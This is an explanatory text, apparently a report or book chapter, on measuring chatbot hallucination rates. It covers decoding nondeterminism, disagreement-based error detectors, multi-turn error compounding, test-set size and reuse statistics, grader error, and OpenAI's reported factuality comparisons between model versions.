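Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often does not. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a calculator that keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001.

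A language model performs billions of additions for each token. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the hardware groups those additions, so the same question may produce slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. This rarely matters when one token scores much higher than the rest. But when "30" and "60" have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer is then based on a different deadline.

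Engineers can write software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, but it usually runs more slowly. Users of a commercial chatbot generally cannot insist on this. The provider may also replace the model, change its standing instructions or move it to different hardware without renaming the product, so a test result from March may not apply to the chatbot that patients use in June, even at the same temperature.

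Computer code is useful for measuring this variation because researchers can run each version and compare what it does. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT's models five times. At the default temperature of 1, about half of the problems in two of the three collections, and three quarters in the third, had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. For 40% of the problems in one collection, one program passed every test and another passed none.

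Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but did not eliminate it, contrary to the common belief that this setting guarantees identical output. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the variation at that setting, probably because a longer text contains more points where two tokens are almost equally likely. The models are old and were tested on programming tasks, so the percentages do not carry over to legal or medical advice.

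Researchers who ask each question only once can easily overlook this variation. Ouyang and colleagues looked at 76 papers on code generation and found that only about one in five took it into account. The same risk applies to hallucination tests. If a chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 5% of its replies to a question, a single run will miss the error 95% of the time. Even ten runs will all miss it with a probability of

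0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

A consistent error is easier to find, because one run of the right test case exposes it. It also does more harm until it is found. If 1,000 nurses asked the dose question from the first example, greedy decoding would give all of them a wrong answer, while sampling would give about 700 of them one.

### The same question in other words

Greedy decoding makes the answer repeatable only for the same exact wording. One tenant might ask, "How long do I have to appeal?" and another, "I have 60 days to appeal, right?" The model computes different probabilities for each question, so it could tell the first tenant 30 days and the second 60, and give the same two answers each time those questions are repeated.

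Sending a chatbot the same text 100 times shows how much its answers vary because of sampling and hardware. To find out whether the answers depend on details that should not matter, a test has to reword the question. A chatbot can get a perfect score on the repetition test and still give the wrong deadline to everyone who phrases the question in an unexpected way.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, separated these two kinds of variation in a study of travel choices. They asked models to estimate how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 US airports. When they repeated the same prompt up to 20 times, the most likely destinations soon stabilised. When they changed the traveller's circumstances or the season, the estimates shifted by a moderate amount. Estimates from Llama models of different sizes differed even more, although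 each model was fairly consistent with itself.

Travel preferences have no correct answer, so the study cannot show how rewording affects factual errors. It does show that a model can be stable without being reliable. Each Llama model gave steady estimates for the same traveller, but those estimates could not all have been right.

Changes in wording are harder to judge for a legal or medical chatbot because some of them should change the answer. A dose may depend on the patient's age, and an appeal period may depend on the court. A tester has to write versions of a question that differ in style but keep every relevant fact, then check each response against the same reference answer.

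### What disagreement can reveal

Different answers to the same question can alert users to an error. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so anyone who saw all three could tell that at least two were wrong, even without knowing the right one.

Software that looks for disagreement has to compare meanings, because "30 days" and "thirty days" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, does this by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. In its simplest form, it measures how widely the answers are spread:

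H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose the chatbot answers the tenant's question ten times, with five answers of 30 days, four of 60 and one of 90. The entropy is about 1.36, which suggests that the chatbot should abstain or look the rule up. If all ten answers are 60 days, the entropy is zero. It is also zero if all ten are 30 days, so the measure cannot separate a consistent error from a consistent truth.

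Disagreement between repeated answers is less likely to reveal a mistake when the model gives that mistake a high probability. If the wrong dose has a probability of 0.6, five samples will all give that dose 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time. If it has a probability of 0.98, all five will give it about 90% of the time.

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, also warn that agreement measures the stability of an answer rather than its truth. They compared semantic entropy with other detectors on four sets of general questions. Each detector's score was the probability that it rated a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so guessing would score 50%. Semantic entropy scored 75% to 80% with Llama-2-7B and 60% to 81% with Qwen2.5-7B. Both are small, older models, but even at the best of these scores, many wrong answers look as safe as correct ones.

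The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested gives a rough idea of how common consistent errors are in newer models. It missed about a third of the wrong answers from three of the models and about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. The models made each of these missed errors twice, and asking a third time would probably catch only some of them.

Asking about a claim in a new conversation can catch errors that repeating the original question misses, but it doesn't catch all of them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked about Hale in a new conversation, it said he had gone to Bowdoin College, which exposed the mistake. GPT-4 also claimed that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. When the researchers checked that claim the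 same way, it repeated the claim and added that Smith had graduated in 1917. Smith never attended Dartmouth, but only an outside source could have revealed the error.

Comparing answers from different models, or answers to different wordings of a question, may expose a mistake that one model repeats for one wording. Neither check is independent, though, because models often learn from similar text and can share its errors. Copies of the same model offer even less protection, as Jang and colleagues showed when they tested medical panels.

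Greedy decoding hides most of this information. In the first dose example, the model gave the wrong answer a probability of only 0.6, so several sampled answers would probably have disagreed with each other. Five greedy runs would normally all give the wrong dose, and a nurse who repeated the question to be safe would become more confident in that dose.

Developers can show the user the repeatable greedy answer, sample several other answers in the background, and flag the reply if those answers conflict with it. This multiplies the computation needed for each reply.

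Using the token probabilities behind the greedy answer needs less computation. Averaging them over a whole reply can hide a doubtful number. In a reply with 100 words at 99% and one at 35%, for example, the average is 98%. Qiao and colleagues instead average the probabilities of each pair of neighbouring words and keep the lowest result. That would be 67% here, low enough to flag the doubtful number. For Llama-2-7B, this method detected errors clearly better than semantic entropy on two of the four question sets, using only one answer. But the provider has to make the probabilities available, and a confident error will still have high probabilities.

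### Errors carried through a conversation

Suppose the chatbot told the tenant that she has 60 days to appeal, and she replies that the court ruled on 3 March. The chatbot counts forward and gives her 2 May as the last day. Its arithmetic is right, but the true deadline is 2 April. If she then asks for a plan, the chatbot may tell her to spend April gathering documents. Each reply follows from the one before, which makes the original error harder to notice.

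Fan and colleagues built *HalluHard* to measure hallucinations in conversations like this. It has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford study of legal research tools, and the medical ones from published treatment guidelines. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The model being tested receives the whole conversation each time and has to cite a source for its factual claims.

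For law, medicine and research, a model grader takes up to five claims from each answer, finds the cited source and reads its full text. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source is wrong or does not support what the model wrote. These are the claim-level rates for two of the strongest models in the February 2026 paper:

| | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% |
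| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% |

Without search, the models had to cite medical guidelines from memory. A true statement about a cancer drug counts as a hallucination if the cited guideline does not contain it, so the medical figures without search do not mean that three quarters or more of the statements were false. Search did not improve GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions. Newer models have since replaced both models.

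The grader agreed with two human annotators on 97% of judgements about whether a reference was right and 88% of judgements about whether the reference supported the claim. That is good agreement, but the check covered only ten answers, all about research papers. Legal and medical sources may be harder to judge.

In the subjects that required citations, the models hallucinated at higher rates in later turns. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their earlier mistakes, because between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers appeared again later. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. At least 80% of the wrong references did not reappear, and follow-up questions may ask for finer details that are harder to get right.

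In the programming conversations, hallucinations became less common in later turns, apparently because users moved from requesting a whole program to requesting fixes to one part of it. To separate the effect of an earlier error from the effect of the follow-up question, researchers could ask the same follow-up question in two versions of a conversation, one with the original mistake and one with a corrected first answer.

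Some models hallucinated less in these conversations when they reasoned before replying. GPT-5.2's legal hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and between 25.7% and 33.5% with it on, although more reasoning did not always help. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every reasoning setting, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek did no better than the ordinary version.

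A user who doubts an answer should therefore ask again in a new conversation, where the earlier mistake is no longer part of the input. The check works best if the question leaves out the doubtful claim. "How long do I have to appeal a small-claims judgment?" is safer than "Is it true that I have 60 days?" For a deadline or a dose, the user still needs to read the rule or label itself, because the new conversation may produce the same error.

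Developers face a similar problem with test cases that have only one question and one answer. These can reveal the false deadline but not whether the chatbot would later correct it. To test that, a developer could put a known error into the chatbot's first reply, ask a follow-up question that depends on the error, and check whether the next reply corrects it.

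## What a set of test questions can show, by size and by reuse

A hypothetical welfare office has a chatbot that answers questions about housing, disability and unemployment benefits. The staff ask it 100 questions, check the answers against the rules, and find five wrong. They want to know how often the chatbot misleads claimants, and whether it is worth writing 1,000 questions or even 10,000. More questions would give a more precise error rate. Even if the staff fix every failure they find, whether more questions would also improve the chatbot depends on what causes the errors.

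### How precise the error rate is

Assume for now that the questions are a random sample of what claimants ask. If a share p̂ of n answers is wrong, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n).

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. The formula is crude when there are only a few errors, so these figures come from a refined version, the Wilson interval:

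| Wrong answers | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 500 of 10,000 | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |

The interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, so ten times as many questions make it only about three times narrower. If the office has promised an error rate below 10%, 100 questions are too few to tell whether it has kept the promise, but 1,000 are enough.

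A perfect score leaves some doubt too. If a program fails on each input with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set out for aircraft and reactor controls. The chance of no failures is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

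(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With no failures in 100 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The limit is 0.3% for 1,000 questions and 0.03% for 10,000. If claimants ask a million questions a year, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 wrong answers.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by a different argument. On their assumptions, an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for the same time again without failing. An office whose chatbot has passed 1,000 questions should therefore not be surprised if it fails at least one of the next 1,000.

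The rule of 3/n also requires independent questions. Suppose the staff take 100 benefit rules and ask about each in ten wordings. A chatbot that gets a rule right in one wording will usually get it right in the others, so the 1,000 questions may give little more information than 100 would. In that case, if the chatbot makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is closer to 3% than to 0.3%.

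### Comparing two versions

The office's supplier now offers a new version and says that it makes fewer mistakes. If the old version is wrong 5% of the time and the new one 4%, the staff need surprisingly many questions to see the difference. When each version gets its own random sample, the number of questions per version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For 5% and 4%, the sum is

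7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,700.

With 1,000 questions per version, the staff would miss the improvement about four times out of five. They might reject a chatbot that would give claimants a fifth fewer wrong answers.

Putting the same questions to both versions is much cheaper. Most questions are easy for both or hard for both, so they don't help to decide which version is better. Only the questions where one version is right and the other wrong matter. If the new version corrects a share b of the answers and spoils a share c, the staff need about

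n = 7.85 × (b + c) ÷ (b − c)².

Suppose the new version corrects 1.5% of the answers and makes another 0.5% wrong, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 4%. The formula then gives about 1,600 questions. On average, 24 answers would get better and eight would get worse. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven among 32 changed answers would happen less than 1% of the time.

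The saving depends on the two versions failing on mostly the same questions. If their errors were unrelated, b + c would be 8.6% and the staff would again need about 6,700 questions. Random sampling of tokens also reduces the saving, because the chatbot's answers then vary between runs, which adds corrections and spoiled answers that have nothing to do with the new version.

### What repairing every failure achieves

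Suppose instead that the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and the staff want to use the test questions to improve it. Assume the best case, in which the developers notice every failure, fix its cause fully and break nothing else.

One repair may correct many answers or only a few. If the chatbot uses last year's payment rates, loading the current table corrects every answer that depends on those rates. If it has the wrong closing date for one town's heating grant, correcting the date helps only people who ask about that grant. A fault type is the set of all wrong answers that one repair would correct, and p is the share of questions it affects.

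A fault type survives testing only if none of the n test questions hits it. The chance of that is (1 − p) for one question and (1 − p)ⁿ for all of them. A surviving type goes on spoiling a share p of the answers, so it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected error rate. If no question hits two types at once, the error rate that remains is the sum over all types:

remaining error = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The table applies this to three chatbots that all start with an error rate of 10%:

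| Test questions | 10 types, 1% each | 100 types, 0.1% each | 10,000 types, 0.001% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 9.0% | 9.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004% | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.0005% | 9.0% |

If a chatbot has ten common types of fault, 1,000 questions and ten repairs remove nearly all of its error. If it has 10,000 rare types, the developers write 10,000 questions and make about 950 repairs, and the chatbot is still wrong 9% of the time. The three chatbots would score about the same on a first test, since each gets about one answer in ten wrong.

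Developers can sort the failures by cause to estimate how much repairs will help. If the same few causes keep coming up, repairs will help a great deal. If almost every failure has a different cause, the Good-Turing estimate implies that nearly all of the error comes from faults that no test question has exposed yet.

A real chatbot probably makes both common and rare types of error. Suppose five common types cause half of the errors and 5,000 rare types cause the other half. The error rate falls from 10% to 6.8% after 100 questions and to just under 5% after 1,000, but 10,000 questions only bring it to 4.5%. A developer who extrapolated from the first 1,000 questions would greatly overestimate the improvement from the next 9,000.

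The size of a fault type also depends on how the developers repair the fault. If they train the chatbot on each town's heating grant separately, every grant is a rare fault type. If they instead connect the chatbot to an up-to-date database of grants, thousands of rare types could become one common type, which would move the chatbot from the last column of the table towards the first.

### Diminishing returns in ordinary software

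Engineers met this problem decades ago with conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as testing exposed them. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054.

Their explanation is the same as in the fault-type model. Testing tends to expose the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing one such fault barely improves reliability, but a program with enough of them can still fail often.

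The first few repairs can greatly reduce a program's failure rate. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, one program failed on 98% of its inputs after the removal of the first bug, on 11% after the second and on 0.26% after the third. Three more repairs brought the rate down only to 0.08%. Butler and Finelli extended the trend to estimate what it would take to reach a target suited to aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. The developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 10¹⁴ test cases, or 340,000 years at ten tests a second. A benefits chatbot doesn't need to be that reliable, but the example shows how quickly the number of tests needed to find the next bug rises.

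The formula also has a worst case. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, derives it by asking which value of p makes p(1 − p)ⁿ largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 1/(n + 1). A much more common fault would almost certainly have shown up in n tests, and a much rarer one does little harm. At the worst value, the contribution of one fault is just under 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. For N faults, the total is below

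N ÷ (en).

The limit is 3.7% for 100 faults and 1,000 tests. The middle chatbot in the table reaches it almost exactly, because each of its faults affects one question in 1,000. The limit is 37% for 10,000 faults and 10,000 tests, which isn't useful because the error rate was already lower than that before testing.

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield compared an equivalent limit for running time with records of real systems. One generation of telephone exchanges sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the limit required. Real programs can do better than the worst case because their faults differ in frequency. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they write that prior research suggests failure rates are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a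 bell curve. The rates can then span a very wide range, as in the chatbot with both common and rare faults.

At the other extreme, Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults. Testing and repair would never change its failure rate. A chatbot that has to recall very many unrelated facts is close to this case.

There are reasons to expect worse results for chatbots than the fault model predicts. Engineers can estimate N, the number of faults in a program, from the program's size, but nobody has a comparable estimate for a language model. The fault model also assumes that a repair changes nothing else, but rewriting a chatbot's instructions or retraining it can change its answers to questions unrelated to the failure. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that the only way to trust a repair seems to be to run the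 program for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure.

Developers may also need to see several failures before they understand the cause. If they repair each fault only after it has caused three failures, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit triples.

### When developers reuse the questions

After 10,000 questions and about 950 repairs, the chatbot with rare faults would pass every question in its test set but still get 9% of new questions wrong. The staff could rerun the old questions as a regression set to check that the repairs hold, but the error rate of zero on those questions would not be the rate claimants face.

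A test score can become misleading even if nobody repairs a single failure. Suppose the developers write 20 versions of the chatbot's instructions, test them all on the same questions and keep the one with the fewest errors. If every version has a true error rate of 5% and they fail independently, the winner will on average appear to have an error rate of:

- 1.4% on 100 questions
- 3.8% on 1,000 questions
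- 4.6% on 10,000 questions

The winning version was lucky with this set, and its rate on new questions will be 5%. If the versions shared most of their errors, their scores would differ less, so the gap between the winner's rate on this set and its rate on new questions would be smaller.

Statisticians can correct for this if they know in advance which 20 versions the developers will test. But developers usually look at the results, decide on a change and test again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) call this adaptive analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Each new version then depends on earlier scores from the same questions, so those questions are no longer a fresh sample for it.

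Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls developers' access to the held-out questions. The developers can use their own training questions freely. To check a result, the algorithm compares the average on the training questions with the average on the held-out ones. If the two are close, the developers learn only that. If they differ, the algorithm returns the held-out average with random noise added. The developers therefore learn too little about the held-out questions to tune a system to them easily, and Dwork and colleagues prove that a suitable amount of noise prevents overfitting, here meaning fitting the quirks of the test set. The guarantee covers a very large number of checks, provided that the two averages differ in only a limited number of them.

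A second, simpler method gives developers only yes-or-no answers, such as whether a version's accuracy is above 95%. Ten such answers can form at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, so they can lead to at most 1,024 different final versions (if nothing else the developers do depends on the test set). Suppose every version chosen in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a badly misleading score. The version they end up with then has at most a 1,024-in-a-million chance, or about 0.1%. Developers who read every failed question learn far more than ten yes-or-no answers would tell them, so the same calculation puts almost no useful limit on their risk.

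The guarantees assume that the held-out questions are a random sample from the same source as future questions, so they do not apply if claimants start asking about a new benefit.

### How much reuse inflates scores in practice

Dwork and colleagues mention ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a test set that competitors reused adaptively many times. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked whether this reuse had inflated the scores. The researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and a second image collection, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

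Accuracy fell significantly on the new images, as it would if the models had overfit to the old ones. But the models ranked in almost the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the newer models had mainly exploited quirks of the old images, their advantage should have shrunk. The researchers therefore think the new images were slightly harder and that reuse probably didn't cause the drop.

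This is good evidence that a heavily reused test set can still rank models correctly. Such a test set is less reliable for estimating the error rate itself, because every model did worse on new images collected in nearly the same way.

More recently, Artificial Analysis compared models' net scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1 of its hallucination benchmark. Across 86 models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The average public score was 0.2 points lower than the average private score, on a scale from −100 to 100.

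The correlation alone would prove little, because it would be just as high if every model had gained ten points by memorising the public questions. The average difference rules that out, since memorisation should raise public scores, and they were slightly lower. A few of the 86 models could still have inflated scores that don't show up in the average. The company may also have removed some memorised questions when it dropped those it considered too easy.

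A small team that reads each failure and rewrites its chatbot until the failure goes away is in a situation closer to the NOHARM experiment than to either of the earlier examples. In that experiment, models scored almost perfectly on published medical cases but not on private ones. The welfare office could use 1,000 questions for repairs and another 1,000, which the developers never see, for measurement. If it changes the chatbot after reading failures from the second group, it needs new questions for the next measurement.

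### When the grader makes mistakes

Checking 10,000 answers by hand is slow, so the office may use a model grader. Suppose the answers contain 10,000 claims, of which 100 (1%) are false. The grader catches 90 of the false claims but also wrongly flags 297 (3%) of the 9,900 true ones. It therefore reports 387 errors, a rate of 3.9%, and more than three quarters of the claims it flags are true.

In general, if p is the true rate, s is the share of false claims that the grader catches and f is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags,

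reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Even if the developers eliminated every false claim, the reported rate would fall only from 3.9% to 3%. For a chatbot with a true rate of 30%, the same grader would report 29.1%, because the false claims it misses and its false alarms nearly cancel out.

More test questions do not help, since they only make the 3.9% more precise. The staff can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

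p = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f).

With the right values, this gives 1%. But if the staff believe f is 2% when it is really 3%, they get 2.1%, and if they believe it is 4%, they get a rate below zero. To know f to within half a percentage point, they would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 4,500 true claims by hand. *HalluHard* checked its grader on only ten answers.

Grader errors also make it harder to compare versions. To tell a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% at 80% power, the staff would need about 4,700 independent claims from each version with a perfect grader, but about 29,000 with this one. Even then, the comparison would be fair only if the grader made mistakes equally often on both versions. A new version that writes more detailed claims could trigger more false alarms even if it were no less accurate. The same uncertainty affects the low error rates that OpenAI reports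 with a model grader.

The office can remove most of the false alarms with little work by having a benefits adviser check only the 387 flagged claims, which would leave the 90 real errors. This would not find the ten errors that the grader missed, so the adviser should also check a random sample of the claims that passed. Some human verdicts will still be wrong, since even the researchers in Jang's study often disagreed about medical claims.

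### When claimants ask different questions

All the calculations so far assume that the test questions are a random sample of what claimants ask. Questions written by staff may be quite different, because staff know the names of the benefits, include the relevant facts and ask one thing at a time. A claimant may instead write that her hours have been cut and ask what will happen to her rent.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 test questions are about unemployment benefits and ten are about disability, although half of all claimants ask about disability. If a fault makes 10% of the disability answers wrong, there is a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance that none of the ten questions reveals it. In that case, 5% of all claimants would get wrong answers because of an undetected fault. A fault that made 10% of the unemployment answers wrong would almost certainly show up in the 990 questions.

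Bishop works through a similar case for an ordinary program with a shared part and two branches of equal length. In testing, 99% of runs take one branch, but in use the runs are split evenly. The other branch runs 50 times as often in use as in testing, and the worst-case limit on failures, averaged over the whole program, becomes 17 times as high. The limit stays the same if test runs are split evenly, even when use is uneven. Spreading test questions widely is therefore a sensible precaution when nobody knows what people will ask.

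A mix of questions that works well for finding faults can give a poor estimate of the overall error rate. The office can correct this by measuring the error rate for each subject separately and weighting each rate by how often claimants ask about that subject. If claimants' questions are split equally between unemployment and disability, and the chatbot gets 2% of the unemployment questions and 12% of the disability questions wrong, the overall rate is 7%. The staff still need enough questions on each subject, because ten disability questions would give only a very rough error rate.

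Even questions taken from real conversations go out of date. In the telephone exchange data, failures became more frequent again after long use, apparently because companies installed exchanges at new sites with different settings and patterns of calls. For a benefits chatbot, the right answers also change. When the government raises a payment in April, a reply that passed in March becomes wrong, but a test set with the old reference answer will still mark it as correct.

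## OpenAI's tests on high-stakes questions and on errors users reported

A billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and the company can take test questions from their conversations, including ones in which users reported an error. Since 2025 it has used such questions to compare new models with old ones, and in most comparisons the new models made far fewer factual errors. It is much harder to tell from these comparisons how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use, or whether collecting examples of errors helped to reduce them.

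### Three sets of prompts and one grader

The current method appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card, which is the technical report that a company publishes with a new model. OpenAI released it in August 2026 for two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, for subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that became the default for free users. It tested both on three sets of prompts:

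- **Factuality-heavy prompts** represent ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts.
- **User-flagged failures** are conversations, without identifying details, in which users of earlier models reported a factual error.
- **High-stakes prompts** are difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

OpenAI chose prompts that were likely to cause hallucinations so that the test would still reveal differences between models. It warns that the results do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

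Suppose the tenant learns that she had 30 days to appeal, not 60, and reports the chatbot's answer. OpenAI could remove her name from the conversation, give it to a new model, and have a grader model check the new reply using web search. OpenAI uses the grader's results to calculate error rates per claim and per response for each test set.

Web access lets the grader check recent facts, but the grader may also find the same sources the chatbot used. If an outdated page gives a deadline of 60 days, both could find that page, and the grader would approve the wrong deadline.

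OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a check of an earlier grader. People independently judged claims the grader had extracted from answers, and their verdicts matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That could well be true, given how often the researchers in Jang's study disagreed with each other. But OpenAI does not say how many claims people checked or how often each side turned out to be right.

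The 75% agreement rate is also hard to apply to ordinary answers. In the same round of tests, the grader marked 12.9% of the claims by GPT-4o, an older model, as wrong, the highest rate of the four models compared. Even if people had checked a random sample of GPT-4o's claims and rejected every "wrong" verdict, that would explain only 12.9 of the 25 points of disagreement. The other 12.1 points would have to be claims that the grader passed and people called wrong. People would then have found almost as many errors as the grader, with no overlap between the two sets, which is hard to believe.

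The claims that people checked were therefore probably more disputed than usual, and the grader may do better on ordinary ones. Still, the 75% agreement rate does not measure how many of the errors the grader reports are false alarms, which can outnumber real errors when real errors are rare. OpenAI gives no newer agreement figure in the hallucination section of the August 2026 card.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

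In August 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 and earlier models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. According to a chart by OpenAI, the fast version, gpt-5-main, got 9.6% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, and 11.6% of its responses had a major error, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. The version that reasons before it answers, gpt-5-thinking, improved more, with a share of wrong claims 65% lower than that of its predecessor, o3.

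Shorter answers probably account for some of the fall in bad responses. GPT-4o's answers contained 6.8 correct claims on average, and gpt-5-main's contained 5.9. Combined with the claim-level rates, this implies about 1.0 wrong claim per answer for GPT-4o and 0.6 for gpt-5-main. gpt-5-main therefore gave users nearly 40% fewer wrong claims per answer, but also 13% fewer correct ones.

The size of the improvement depended on the test. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking got 40% wrong without web access and o3 got 46% wrong, so the newer model's error rate was only 13% lower. OpenAI also ran two public tests of longer answers, LongFact and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. On those, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. o3 itself graded these tests by listing the claims in each answer, checking them on the web in batches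 of ten, and marking each one true, false or unsure. If o3 graded its own answers more leniently, the real gap was larger.

In 2026, OpenAI mostly announced differences between models rather than error rates. The results below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), from the July and August system cards for GPT-5.6, and from Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026):

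| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | high-stakes | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | user-flagged | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | user-flagged | slightly fewer errors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | all three sets | error rates about 60% lower |
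| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | high-stakes | error rates over 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | the other two sets | error rates about 30% lower |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | its predecessor | user-flagged | about half as many mistakes |

OpenAI reported two very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, it found a slight improvement over GPT-5.5 on the flagged conversations. In August, it found a large improvement when it compared a newer version, tuned for ChatGPT, with GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick model that most people had been using. Both results can be right, but the claim that "GPT-5.6 Sol makes 60% fewer errors" applies only to the August comparison.

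Counting errors can also miss an improvement that a user would notice. In its announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI shows two models checking algebra in which a student has expanded an equation wrongly. The older model approves the work, finds that the answer does not satisfy the equation, and wrongly concludes that no solution exists. The newer model also approves the work at first, but then finds the mistake and gives the right solution. Both responses contain a false statement, so a measure of the share of responses that contain an error would count them the same, although only the newer model's response would help the student.

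The GPT-6 models continued the trend. Help Net Security reports that on flagged conversations, GPT-6 Sol came close to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's larger and more expensive model. With more effort per answer, GPT-6 Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost. Anyone who uses these figures needs to check which version they describe, because OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to ChatGPT on 7 October, replaced it with a new version on 29 October, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. It also issued an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra.

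### Why the reductions do not give an everyday error rate

In the text of the August card, OpenAI gives the reductions but not the underlying rates. A 60% reduction could mean that the share of bad answers fell from 50% to 20%, or from 5% to 2%. Even if OpenAI had given the rates, they would apply only to prompts chosen for their difficulty.

It is tempting to chain the results together. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was about 60% lower again, which suggests that Sol makes

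0.475 × 0.40 = 19%

as many errors as GPT-5.3 Instant. This would be right only if both tests used the same prompts, the same grader, the same version of GPT-5.5 Instant and the same way of counting. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June, between the two tests. The May result may also be a number of claims rather than a rate. OpenAI writes that the new model's answers were "tighter". If they contained 20% fewer claims (an invented figure), then 52.5% fewer false claims would mean an error rate only 41% lower, since 0.475 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.59.

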